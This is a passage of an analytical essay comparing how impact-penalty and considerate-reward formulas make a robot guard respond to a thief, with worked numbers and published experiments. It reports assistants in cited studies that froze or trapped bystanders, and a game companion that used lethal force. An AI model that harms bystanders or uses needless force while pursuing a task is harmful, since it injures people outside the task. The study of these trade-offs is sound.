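The robot intervenes when doing so scores higher than doing nothing. Let $R$ be the reward for saving the parcel and $c$ the cost of acting. Let $G$ be the owner's gain compared with the theft, $L$ the thief's loss, and $w_o$ and $w_t$ the weights on the two people. For every formula in the table except the worst case, subtracting the score for doing nothing leaves

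$$R - c + \kappa\, w_o G \;>\; w_t L.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the formula credits the owner's gain, 0 if it ignores the gain, and −1 if it penalizes the gain. In words, the reward minus the cost, plus any credited gain, must exceed the weighted loss to the attacker.

| Formula | $R - c$ | $\kappa\, w_o G$ | $w_t L$ | Margin for locking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, losses only | 7 | 0 | 20 | −13 |
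| Inaction baseline, absolute change | 7 | −60 | 20 | −73 |
| Plain sum, theft in the model | 7 | 60 | 20 | 47 |
| Plain sum, theft not in the model | 7 | 0 | 20 | −13 |

The initial-state version matches the plain sum as long as the robot only restores what the owner had at the start, and it gives no credit for anything beyond that. The worst-case formula depends only on whoever is worst off, so the robot intervenes if $R - c$ plus the lowest value after acting exceeds the lowest value after doing nothing.

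The first and last rows have the same margin. If the model doesn't predict the theft, a formula designed to give credit for helping the owner behaves just like one that gives no such credit.

The condition also gives the task reward needed to make up for a missing credit. Under the losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline, a reward above 23 is enough for a lock-out and one above 61 is enough for a lock-in. With a reward between the two, the guard locks the thief out if it can and otherwise does nothing, which is arguably how a cautious guard should behave. Under the absolute-change penalty, the reward must exceed 83 for a lock-out.

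Reducing the overall penalty weight $\beta$ has a similar effect. The losses-only robot locks the thief out if $7 > 20\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below 0.35. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and, for their exact agents, chose the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward. If a designer used this rule while training the guard on thefts, only 0.3 would pass, and the guard would lock the thief out with a margin of 1. But if all training took place on quiet nights, the parcel would be safe whatever the robot did, so every weight would pass. The designer would then choose 1,000, and the guard would do nothing when a thief came.

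The absolute-change penalty needs a weight below 0.0875, which is lower than any Krakovna and colleagues tried. Their search in the relative-reachability experiments began at 0.1.

### A published case with a trespasser

In the published experiment closest to the storeroom example, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put three agents in a grid. They are a robot and two others, called Alice and Bob in the group's later account. Each agent wants to reach an exit and loses 1 point per step. The shortest route crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The robot goes first and can give up 50 points to build a fence.

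The robot's coefficients for itself and Bob are both 1. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it builds the fence, which forces Bob to take the longer route as well.

This is the condition for intervening in a different setting. No task reward depends on the fence, so $R - c$ is −50. If Alice's coefficient is $\alpha$ and the fence costs Bob $d$ extra steps, building it is worthwhile when

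$$-50 + 20\alpha > d.$$

With a coefficient of 10, the left side is 150, far more than the number of extra steps in a detour. With a coefficient of 1, it is −30, so the robot keeps out of the garden but lets Bob trample it. The fence becomes worthwhile when the coefficient exceeds 2.5 plus 0.05 for each extra step Bob has to take.

Bob is a trespasser at most, but the experiment shows that a considerate robot can protect one person by obstructing another. The conditions were favourable, because the formula gave credit for Alice's gain, the robot could learn which way Bob would walk, and Bob lost only a few steps, whereas a thief may lose much more.

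*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines the same kind of exchange from the side of the person who loses. It defines a local tradeoff action as one that increases the user's long-run empowerment while reducing the bystander's. It proves that the bystander ends up disempowered, regardless of the size of the user's gain, if the assistant chooses such actions often enough for the bystander's losses to exceed their gains elsewhere. A reviewer who tested only for disempowerment would therefore flag a robot for locking out a thief, however much it had saved the owner.

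### A thief whose values are larger

Suppose that the thief's values are all four times as large, and nothing else changes.

| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of returns | 20 + 240 = 260 | 7 + 80 + 160 = 247 | 9 + 80 + 0 = 89 |
| Worst case | min(20, 240) = 20 | 7 + min(80, 160) = 87 | 9 + min(80, 0) = 9 |

Under the plain sum, the robot now leaves the thief alone, because the thief's loss from a lock-out has grown from 20 to 80 while the owner's gain is still 60. The break-even point is a factor of 3.35, where the thief's loss reaches 67. The initial-state version fails the same way because the thief's starting value grows too. The worst-case formula still favours a lock-out, because the owner is now the worst-off person unless the robot locks the thief in.

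The numbers may be larger only because the designer scored the thief's goals in smaller units, not because the thief wants the parcel more.

Dividing by a scaling term, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does, doesn't solve the problem. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive number doesn't change the AUP reward, provided that the scaling term is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. But here only the thief's numbers have changed, and dividing everything by a common term leaves the thief's loss just as large compared with the owner's gain.

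Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by measuring capability as a discounted probability of attaining a goal, which always lies between 0 and 1. They note that this rules out domination by "utility monsters", hypothetical beings whose utilities are so large that their interests outweigh everyone else's. A designer could set a similar limit in the storeroom by dividing each person's values by the highest value that person can reach. In a lock-out, the thief would then lose a third of the maximum whether the thief's original values were 60 and 40 or 240 and 160, and the owner would avoid losing three quarters.

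### A thief who has almost nothing

Now suppose that the thief is destitute, with a value of 30 with the parcel, 5 if locked out and 0 if locked in.

| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of returns | 20 + 30 = 50 | 7 + 80 + 5 = 92 | 9 + 80 + 0 = 89 |
| Worst case | min(20, 30) = 20 | 7 + min(80, 5) = 12 | 9 + min(80, 0) = 9 |

Under the worst-case formula, the robot does nothing, because intervening would leave the thief with only 5. It therefore allows a theft that leaves the owner with 20 and the thief with 30, making the owner the poorer of the two. Even people who would approve of leaving a parcel to someone with almost nothing might object to this result.

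The plain sum still favours locking the thief out over locking the thief in, but only by 3 points. A thief who has little outside the storeroom loses only a little more by being locked in than by being locked out. If a locked-out thief's value were below 2, the robot would lock the thief in because that takes less effort.

The generalized Gini function that Alamdari and colleagues suggest falls between the plain sum and the worst case. If the worse-off person's weight is $w$ and the other person's is 1, doing nothing scores $20w + 30$ and locking the thief out scores $7 + 5w + 80$. The robot locks the thief out only if $w$ is below 3.8, so a moderate preference for the worse-off person still protects the owner in this example.

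Dividing by each person's maximum, which corrected the scale problem, makes the poverty problem worse. A lock-out takes 25 of the destitute thief's 30 points, or 83%, while the theft takes 60 of the owner's 80 points, or 75%. Even with a plain sum of these proportions, the robot does nothing if it has no task reward or costs to consider. The division removes the real difference between losing 25 points and losing 60, along with arbitrary differences in units.

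Heitzig and Potham go further and protect a person's last choice almost absolutely. On their scale, two attainable goals give a person one bit of power, and a single goal gives none. They prove that reducing one person from one bit to zero cannot be offset by any gains to $k$ other people who start with one bit each, if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1,$$

where $\xi$ is the parameter for inequality aversion. With $\xi = 2$, one person's last choice outweighs any gain to three others. If "have the parcel" is one of a thief's only two attainable goals, a lock-out removes that last choice. The robot would then refuse to lock the door for three owners whom the theft would leave with two attainable goals each, however many goals it could save for them.

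Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. That is a good reason not to lock someone in but a weaker reason not to lock someone out, because a right to some minimum of choice need not include a right to choose theft. They did not investigate how people affect one another's power, as a thief affects the victim's.

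### A saboteur in a factory

The same method applies when an attacker harms many people slightly. Turner and colleagues point out that damage to expensive factory equipment impedes many objectives, because the same equipment can make many kinds of widget. Suppose a saboteur is about to break a machine that 60 workers share, which will lower each worker's value from 50 to 49. The saboteur's values and the robot's reward and costs are the same as in the original storeroom example.

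| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, losses only | 0 | −13 | −51 |
| Inaction baseline, absolute change | 0 | −73 | −111 |
| Plain sum of returns | 2,940 + 60 = 3,000 | 7 + 3,000 + 40 = 3,047 | 9 + 3,000 + 0 = 3,009 |
| Worst case | min(49, 60) = 49 | 7 + min(50, 40) = 47 | 9 + min(50, 0) = 9 |
| Initial state, losses only | 3,000 | 3,047 | 3,009 |

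The workers lose 60 in total, as much as the owner lost in the storeroom, so four of the five formulas lead to the same choices as before. The worst-case formula now fails even though the saboteur isn't destitute, because the worst-off worker still has 49 after the sabotage, while a locked-out saboteur would have 40. Adding more workers would make no difference, because the formula counts only the lowest value.

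The plain sum protects the workers only if the designer includes enough of them. With 10 workers in the model, doing nothing scores 550 and locking the saboteur out scores 547. Locking the saboteur out scores higher only with at least 14 workers. Including that many could be hard when the measure requires detailed knowledge of each person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that adding several bystanders' empowerment to the objective may require unrealistically detailed knowledge of the actions available to each.

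Random sampling would reduce the work but could make individual decisions erratic. Krakovna and colleagues estimated their future-task reward from a sample of 10 possible tasks. If the factory robot sampled 10 of the 61 people and scaled up the result, about one sample in six would include the saboteur. There, the saboteur's loss of 20 would outweigh the nine workers' gains, and the robot would do nothing. With any other sample, which would contain only workers, the robot would lock the door. The estimates are right on average, which helps during a long training run but not if the robot relies on one sample on the day of the sabotage.

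The choice of caring coefficient also depends on the number of people. The considerate reward multiplies each value function by a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1, so each person's share shrinks as the group grows. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues demonstrate a similar effect with a mail-room key that five people are equally likely to need next. With a coefficient of 1, the robot left the key where two of them could reach it. With a coefficient of 5, four could reach it, and with 25, all five could.

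In the storeroom, a weight of 1 per person corresponds to a probability of 1/2 each and a coefficient of 2. If the designer kept the coefficient at 2 in the factory, each of the 61 people would have a weight of 2/61. Compared with doing nothing, locking the saboteur out would then score 7 + 40 × 2/61, or about 8.3. Locking the saboteur in would score 9, because the workers' total gain of 60 cancels the saboteur's loss of 60. The robot would therefore lock the saboteur in unless the designer raised the coefficient above 3.05.

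## Repairs that change whose options count

The most direct repair keeps the losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline but makes the thief's losses count for less by multiplying them by a weight $w$. With the original storeroom figures, locking the thief out then scores $7-20w$, locking the thief in scores $9-60w$, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Weight on the thief | Lock out | Lock in | Robot's choice |
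|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 | −51 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | −3 | −21 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 | 3 | −3 | Lock out |
| 0.02 | 6.6 | 7.8 | Lock in |
| 0 | 7 | 9 | Lock in |

A weight of zero removes the robot's reluctance, but the robot then follows only its task reward and locks the thief in. It locks the thief out only at weights between 0.05 and 0.35. Below 0.05, it locks the thief in, accepting 40 points of extra harm to the thief to save itself 2 points of effort. Above 0.35, the penalty for a lock-out exceeds the robot's net reward, so it does nothing.

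### How the right weight depends on the case

Let $c$ be the cost of each action, $L$ the thief's loss from it, and $R$ the reward for saving the parcel. The robot prefers the lock-out to both alternatives when

$$\frac{c_{\text{out}}-c_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{in}}-L_{\text{out}}} \;<\; w \;<\; \frac{R-c_{\text{out}}}{L_{\text{out}}}.$$

The lower limit is the extra effort of the lock-out divided by the harm it spares the thief. The upper limit is the robot's net reward divided by the harm the lock-out causes. If the formula also includes the owner's gain of 60, as the plain sum of returns does when the robot's model predicts the theft, add that gain to the net reward before dividing to get the upper limit. The lower limit stays the same because both actions save the parcel.

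| Case | Working weights, owner's gain ignored | Working weights, owner's gain credited |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 3.35 |
| Thief's values four times as large | 0.0125 to 0.0875 | 0.0125 to 0.84 |
| Destitute thief | None | 0.4 to 2.68 |
| Reward of 4 instead of 10 | None | 0.05 to 3.05 |
| Lock-out costs 7 instead of 3 | None | 0.15 to 3.15 |

When the formula ignores the owner's gain, no weight works in the last three cases. For the destitute thief, any weight large enough to rule out the lock-in also rules out the lock-out, because the two do almost the same harm.

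When the formula credits the owner's gain, a weight of 0.5 works in all five cases, although the lock-out wins by only half a point in the destitute thief's case. A designer usually has to set the weight before knowing who will turn up, so a moderate reduction combined with credit for the owner is much safer than a small weight alone.

### Negative weights

Giving the thief's losses zero weight leaves a cleaning robot with no reason to stop the thief. The robot earns nothing for a safe parcel, so it scores −3 for a lock-out and −1 for a lock-in. A negative weight gives the robot a reason by turning the thief's losses into reward.

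At a weight of −0.5, the guard scores 17 for locking the thief out and 39 for locking the thief in. The cleaning robot scores 7 and 29 for the same two actions. Any weight below about −0.017 makes the cleaning robot imprison the thief.

None of the cleaning robot's 29 points come from the parcel. If the thief had come in only to shelter from the rain, the robot would score just as much for turning the key. It would also earn reward for anything else that made the thief's life worse, whether or not it prevented a theft.

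Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn in their preprint that someone could deliberately set the caring coefficients to reduce other people's wellbeing or agency. They add that methods for making fair decisions systematic could also make unfair ones systematic. The formula allows a negative weight for a tenant or a business rival as well as for a thief.

Game designers have used negative weights deliberately. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a computer-controlled enemy that tries to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's, on the hypothesis that this will produce adversarial behaviour. The formula also rewards the enemy for being able to influence what the player perceives, which keeps it close to the player even when it can't yet do any harm, in case it can later. This is useful in a game, but it would give a guard robot a reason to keep following a thief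 who has left.

### Weighting options instead of people

A designer can also attach the negative weight to one thing a person might do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have a version of the considerate reward based on options, which here means skills or tasks that other agents may want to carry out. Each option has a set $I$ of states in which an agent can start it. When the robot finishes in state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

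$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{I} P(I)\;\mathbb{1}\big[s' \in I\big],$$

where $P(I)$ is the probability that someone will attempt that option next. The robot therefore earns more for leaving likely options available.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving a negative weight to options that end in states the robot dislikes. In their example, a deer has the option of eating the plants in a vegetable garden, and the robot might build a fence to prevent it. They didn't test this version, but unlike a negative weight on the deer itself, it would let the deer's other options keep their positive weights. The robot would then lose reward for shooting the deer but not for fencing it out.

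In the storeroom, the thief's 60 points consist of 20 for the chance to take the parcel and 40 for everything else. Suppose the designer gives "take the parcel" a weight of $u$ and keeps the weight on everything else at 1. A lock-out removes only the option to take the parcel, while a lock-in removes all the thief's options.

| Robot | Weight $u$ on "take the parcel" | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
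| Guard | 0 | 7 | −31 |
| Guard | −0.5 | 17 | −21 |
| Cleaning robot | 0 | −3 | −41 |
| Cleaning robot | −0.5 | 7 | −31 |

The guard locks the thief out at either weight. With the negative weight, the cleaning robot does too, and neither robot has reason to lock the thief in. The robot also has little reason to guard against unlikely thefts, because the formula multiplies each option by its probability.

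The drawback is that the designer must decide which options are wrongful, and for whom. Taking the parcel is wrong for the thief but not for the owner or for a courier collecting a return. An entitlement baseline requires the same judgement. This repair therefore brings back part of the list that impact penalties were meant to replace.

### Raising the victim's weight

A designer can raise the victim's weight instead of lowering the attacker's. The robot in the garden experiment built its fence because Alice's coefficient was 10, while Bob's stayed at 1.

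In the storeroom example, this repair works only if the formula credits the owner's gain. Giving the owner's options more weight has no effect under a losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline, and it makes the robot more reluctant to act under an absolute-change penalty.

If the formula does credit the gain, let $w_o$ be the owner's weight and keep the thief's at 1. Compared with doing nothing, the scores are

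$$\text{lock out: } 7 + 60w_o - 20, \qquad \text{lock in: } 9 + 60w_o - 60.$$

Raising the owner's weight, $w_o$, adds the same amount to both methods' scores. The robot becomes more willing to act, but it still prefers the lock-out to the harsher method by 38 points. This makes raising $w_o$ safer than reducing the thief's weight to zero.

That advantage depends on both actions protecting the parcel equally well. Suppose the lock-out fails one time in ten, and the thief then gets the parcel. The lock-out's expected score becomes $54w_o - 12$, while the lock-in still scores $60w_o - 51$. The lock-in scores higher if the owner's weight is above 6.5. If that weight were 10, like Alice's coefficient, the robot would imprison the thief for a small improvement in reliability.

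The fence was excessive for a similar reason. The robot gave up 50 points and lengthened Bob's walk to spare Alice a loss of 20. A high weight on the victim can justify almost any loss, including losses to people who have done little or nothing wrong.

### Experiments that protect only one person

Several experiments go further and use a formula that gives zero weight to everyone except the person the assistant protects and, sometimes, the assistant itself.

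Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. Each turn, the companion chooses the action that maximizes

$$0.5\,E_P + 0.2\,E_C + 0.3\,E_T,$$

where $E_P$ is the player's expected empowerment, $E_C$ is the companion's own, and $E_T$ is the companion's influence on what the player perceives. The last term keeps the companion close enough to help. The formula leaves out the enemies' empowerment.

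In one scenario, an enemy faced the player and was ready to shoot. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's weight was above zero, and it would do so even if the enemy was no threat to the companion. When the player's weight was zero, the companion had no reason to help.

The companion therefore has none of the reluctance that a penalty covering everyone can cause. But it also used lethal force, as one might expect when the enemy's losses don't count. The game offered few alternatives, since characters could only move, shoot or wait, though the companion could have stepped into the line of fire. Even if there had been a gentler way to stop the enemy, the companion's formula would not have favoured it.

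Guckelsberger and colleagues had to make two changes that would also matter for a guard robot. One was needed because the companion initially protected the player only if it could plan far enough ahead to foresee the player's death. An injured player could do as much as a healthy one, so an injury didn't reduce the player's empowerment. They changed the companion's predictions so that an injured character's actions would fail more often, and the companion then began to prevent injuries too. A storeroom robot could similarly overlook a series of small thefts if each one left the owner's options unchanged.

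The other change made the companion trust the player. The companion had tended to keep out of the player's shooting range because it treated all the player's possible actions, including an attack, as equally likely. Guckelsberger and colleagues told it to ignore any action by the player that would probably kill the companion. This is sensible for a companion, but a guard that trusted people because of their role would be unprepared for a thief on the staff.

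In the game of tag that Franzmeyer and colleagues designed, helpers also protected a leader from attackers whose options didn't count. These attackers were easier to stop than a real thief would be. They had finished learning before the helpers arrived and couldn't see the helpers, so they never learned to avoid them. Two of the three attackers also had their speed halved. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

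Neither experiment included an innocent bystander, but *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* did. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, broken down by what the assistant could do.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers and pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
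| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants obstructed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes to form a narrow gap and then stood in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because the user did not need to go there.

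The difference in the last row probably comes from how each assistant predicted the bystander's movements. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated those movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The other assistant assumed the bystander moved at random and planned around that, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

These percentages depend on the baseline, which was an assistant that acted at random. That assistant would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, which helps explain why leaving the bystander in the corner counted as disempowerment. It would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which may have made the trained assistants look better in the last row.

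Even so, the results are a strong argument against protecting the owner by leaving everyone else out of the formula, because an assistant that can then freeze a thief can also freeze a neighbour who is in the way. The designer should reduce the weight only for someone the assistant has good reason to consider an attacker, and leave everyone else's weight unchanged.

### A developer's rules for hostile parties

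Language-model agents don't usually have explicit caring coefficients, but their developers still have to decide how much an outsider's interests should count. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, the people and organisations on whose behalf it acts. It should also consider the interests and wellbeing of non-principals, meaning everyone else involved. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

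Claude's constitution comes closest to giving a hostile party's interests a reduced weight. It allows Claude to treat another AI agent with suspicion if that agent is clearly adversarial or has bad intentions, but it does not say that a hostile party's interests stop counting. It also discourages helping someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. A robot that followed these rules would not prop the door open for a thief, but it would still have a reason to avoid harming the thief unnecessarily.

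Anthropic also wants Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Severity favours the lock-out over the lock-in. But the emphasis on direct harm could make a robot reluctant to do either, because the robot itself would restrict the thief, while the thief would commit the theft.

The constitution holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than actions that a principal requested. The owner has asked the guard to protect the parcel, so the guard has more freedom to lock the door. The cleaning robot would need a stronger justification to lock it on its own initiative.

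But the cleaning robot could also warn the owner. The constitution encourages Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this. A warning restricts the thief less than a locked door does, and it leaves the decision to the owner, whose parcel is at risk, as long as they can respond in time.

### When the visitor may be a courier

Every repair that treats attackers differently depends on recognising them. Suppose the visitor is a thief with probability $p$ and otherwise a courier making a delivery. A lock-out would cost the courier 20 and a lock-in would cost 60, the same as for the thief, but the courier's losses count in full. The guard earns its reward of 10 for saving the parcel only if the visitor really is a thief. Under the losses-only penalty, the expected scores are

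$$\begin{aligned}
\text{lock out: } & 10p - 3 - 20\,\big[wp + (1-p)\big],\\
\text{lock in: } & 10p - 1 - 60\,\big[wp + (1-p)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The expression in square brackets is the expected weight on the visitor. The table shows what the robot does as it becomes more confident that the visitor is a thief.

| Weight on a thief | Does nothing | Locks the visitor out | Locks the visitor in |
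|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 88% | Above 88% | Never |
| 0 | Below 77% | 77% to 95% | Above 95% |
| −0.5 | Below 57.5% | 57.5% to 63% | Above 63% |

Uncertainty about who the visitor is provides some of the restraint that a zero weight removes. Even if the thief's losses don't count, the robot uses the gentler method until it is more than 95% sure the visitor is the thief, because the visitor might be the courier. With a negative weight, it would imprison a visitor who had a one-in-three chance of being innocent.

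Crediting the owner's gain makes the robot act on much weaker evidence. At a weight of 0.2, it locks the visitor out when the probability that they are a thief exceeds 27%, rather than 88%. Many of the people it turns away near that threshold will be couriers. This may be acceptable when the owner stands to lose 60 and a courier only 20, but the owner would need to decide whether protecting the parcel is worth so many failed deliveries.

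The robot shows this restraint only if it uses the probability itself. If a classifier labels each visitor "thief" or "not a thief", and the label "thief" sets the visitor's weight to zero, the robot locks in everyone labelled a thief. Suppose one in ten of those visitors is actually a courier. Averaged over all the labelled visitors, locking them in does 6 points of harm to couriers, while locking them out would do 2. The robot therefore does 4 more points of harm to innocent people to save itself 2 points of effort.

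An attacker can also exploit the label by convincing the robot that the courier is a thief, which can remove all of the courier's protection. If the lowest weight is 0.2 instead of zero, the robot may still turn the courier away, but it has no reason to lock the courier in.

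## Repairs that change what counts as a loss

Lowering a thief's weight is safe only to the extent that the robot can correctly identify thieves. A designer can instead leave everyone's weight at 1 and change what the formula counts as a loss, or what it allows to outweigh a loss. The table applies several such changes to the guard robot, starting from a losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline.

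| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | −13 | −51 |
| Credit for the owner's gain | 0 | 47 | 9 |
| Entitlement baseline | 0 | 7 | −31 |
| Entitlement baseline, plus a charge for thefts the robot allows | −60 | 7 | −31 |
| Reward of 30 instead of 10 | 0 | 7 | −31 |
| Owner approves the lock-out | 0 | 7 | −51 |

Every change makes the guard lock the thief out, so the choice between them depends on what else they make a robot do.

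### Crediting the owner's gain

Crediting the owner's gain of 60 raises the score for a lock-out from −13 to 47, provided that the robot's model predicts the theft and the thief's values are not too large. But it also raises the score for a lock-in to 9, so a guard that is too late for a lock-out imprisons the thief. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a way to prevent this. They measure benefit and harm separately, each by comparison with a default action that the designer chooses. An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts one more point of harm for one more point of benefit. They therefore introduce a harm aversion, $\lambda$, which makes each point of harm count $1+\lambda$ times. If the default is doing nothing and the robot adds up the effects on both people, the scores become

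$$\text{lock out: } 7 + 60 - 20(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{lock in: } 9 + 60 - 60(1+\lambda).$$

With any $\lambda$ between 0.15 and 2.35, the guard still locks the thief out if it can, but it does nothing if the only alternative is a lock-in. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, locking the thief out scores 27 and a lock-in scores −51.

The right level of harm aversion varies widely between cases. Richens and colleagues describe an assistant that manages an investment with an expected return of \$100. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10. The assistant chooses the largest stake until its harm aversion $\lambda$ reaches about 11.9, five times the level at which the guard stops protecting the parcel.

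The main drawback of crediting gains is that it encourages interference nobody asked for. A cleaning robot that gets no reward for keeping a parcel safe now scores 37 for locking the thief out, and most owners would be pleased. Now suppose a diner values a sandwich at 5, someone at the next table would value it at 12, and moving it takes 3 off the robot's score. Without harm aversion, the robot gains 4 by taking the sandwich. With harm aversion at $\lambda = 1$, it leaves the diner alone, but it takes the sandwich again if the other person values it at 20.

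*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a hospital could save five patients by kidnapping Billy, a healthy passer-by, and transplanting his organs. If all six lives have equal value, crediting the five patients' gains favours the kidnapping unless $\lambda$ exceeds 4. At a $\lambda$ that high, the guard no longer locks out thieves, so no single value of $\lambda$ protects both Billy and the parcel. Beckers and colleagues suggest minimizing harm instead, measured from a default in which Billy and the patients stay in their current state of health. Relative to that default, taking the organs harms Billy, and not taking them harms nobody.

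### Measuring losses from what people are entitled to

An entitlement baseline is a default of this kind. It describes a world in which everyone keeps what is theirs and nobody commits the wrong in question. In the storeroom example, the owner is entitled to 80 and the thief to 40, which is everything the thief has except the chance to take the parcel.

To charge the robot only for losses it causes, the formula also has to consider what would have happened without it. Let $e_i$ be person $i$'s entitlement, $V_i(\varnothing)$ their value if the robot does nothing, and $V_i(a)$ their value after action $a$. The charge is

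$$\max\big(0,\; \min(e_i,\, V_i(\varnothing)) - V_i(a)\big).$$

The robot is penalized only if its action leaves someone with less than they are entitled to and less than they would have had without it. After a lock-out the thief has 40, so the penalty is zero and the robot scores 7. After a lock-in the thief has nothing, so the penalty is 40 and the robot scores −31. If the robot stands by, the owner falls to 20, but there is no penalty because the robot didn't cause the loss.

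This repair works in several cases where other formulas failed. Multiplying the thief's values by four also multiplies the thief's entitlement by four, so the lock-out still scores 7. The penalty for a lock-out stays at zero whether or not the model predicts the theft. With the destitute thief, whose value is 5 when locked out, the guard scores 7 for a lock-out and 4 for a lock-in.

It also copes well with doubt about who the visitor is. A courier is entitled to make the delivery, so a lock-out costs a courier 20 and a lock-in costs 60. If the visitor is a thief with probability $p$, the guard's expected scores are

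$$\text{lock out: } 30p - 23, \qquad \text{lock in: } 30p - 61.$$

The guard locks the visitor out when it is more than 77% sure that the visitor is a thief, and it never imprisons anyone. Giving the thief's losses zero weight produces the same threshold for a lock-out, but the guard also imprisons visitors when it is more than 95% sure.

The drawback is that somebody has to specify the entitlements. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by comparing a person's outcome with a default utility, but it gives no general recipe for setting that default, which depends heavily on background facts. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin has merely missed a benefit. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the same decision plausibly harms him. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where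 waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The actions, outcomes and utilities can be identical in all these cases, so a robot can't work out the default from them.

But the entitlements need not be exact, and deciding who owns the parcel matters much more than estimating what the thief's freedom is worth. With the owner's entitlement fixed at 80, the guard behaves correctly if the designer sets the thief's anywhere between 2 and 47. Below 2, the guard prefers the lock-in because it takes less effort, and above 47 it does nothing.

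### Losses the robot causes and losses it allows

The formula for caused losses still has a loophole from the inaction baseline. If the cleaning robot drives over the parcel just before the thief takes it, the robot receives no penalty, because the owner would have ended up with 20 anyway.

Philosophers call this preemption. In a version that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, yet Alice has plainly harmed him. They solve this by imagining that Alice leaves the clubs alone while Eve still does what she actually did, which was not to steal them. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict in such cases with a definition of causation that can hold some facts fixed. In the storeroom example, either method compares the crushed parcel with one that neither the robot nor the thief has touched,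 and gives the robot a penalty of 60.

Holding other people's behaviour fixed is not always right. Richens and colleagues compare two further cases. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure. Most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the first, but some philosophers deny that she harms him in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that whoever asks whether an action was harmful has to choose which effects count. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. A designer would face the same problem if the robot could save the parcel only by damaging it slightly.

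Charging the robot for thefts it allows is a separate decision. *Quantifying Harm* does so by comparing an action with every alternative. Leaving aside the conditions on causation, the harm to a person with default utility $d$ is

$$\max_{a'}\; \max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(a')) - u(a)\big),$$

where $u(a)$ is the person's utility after the action taken and $u(a')$ is their utility after an alternative. If the guard stands by, the owner has 20 but could have had 80, so the harm is 60. The definition of Richens and colleagues gives the same three scores if the default action is locking the thief out. If the default is doing nothing, it gives 0, −13 and −51, which are the scores of the unrepaired penalty.

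| Robot | What it pays for | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Losses it causes | 0 | 7 | −31 |
| Guard | Losses it causes or allows | −60 | 7 | −31 |
| Cleaning robot | Losses it causes | 0 | −3 | −41 |
| Cleaning robot | Losses it causes or allows | −60 | −3 | −41 |

A guard that sees the thief in time locks the thief out under both rules. If the guard is late, the extra penalty leads it to imprison the thief instead of standing by. The penalty also gives the cleaning robot a reason to lock the door or, if the robot is late, to imprison the thief.

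Beckers and colleagues argue for counting omissions with an example from medicine. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive under either treatment. Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default, so they find that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues get 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, because a patient who dies under Treatment 1 may have been curable by Treatment 2. They point out that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same rule would count no harm when a guard never locks a door.

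Richens and colleagues reply with an example that is almost the same as the storeroom case. Alice could give Bob a golf club but doesn't have to. Neither of them knows that Eve plans to rob Bob, or that she wouldn't if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the club, and Eve robs Bob. To count the robbery as a harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after he is robbed. But with that default, Alice has also harmed Bob, since she could have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues think she has only failed to benefit him.

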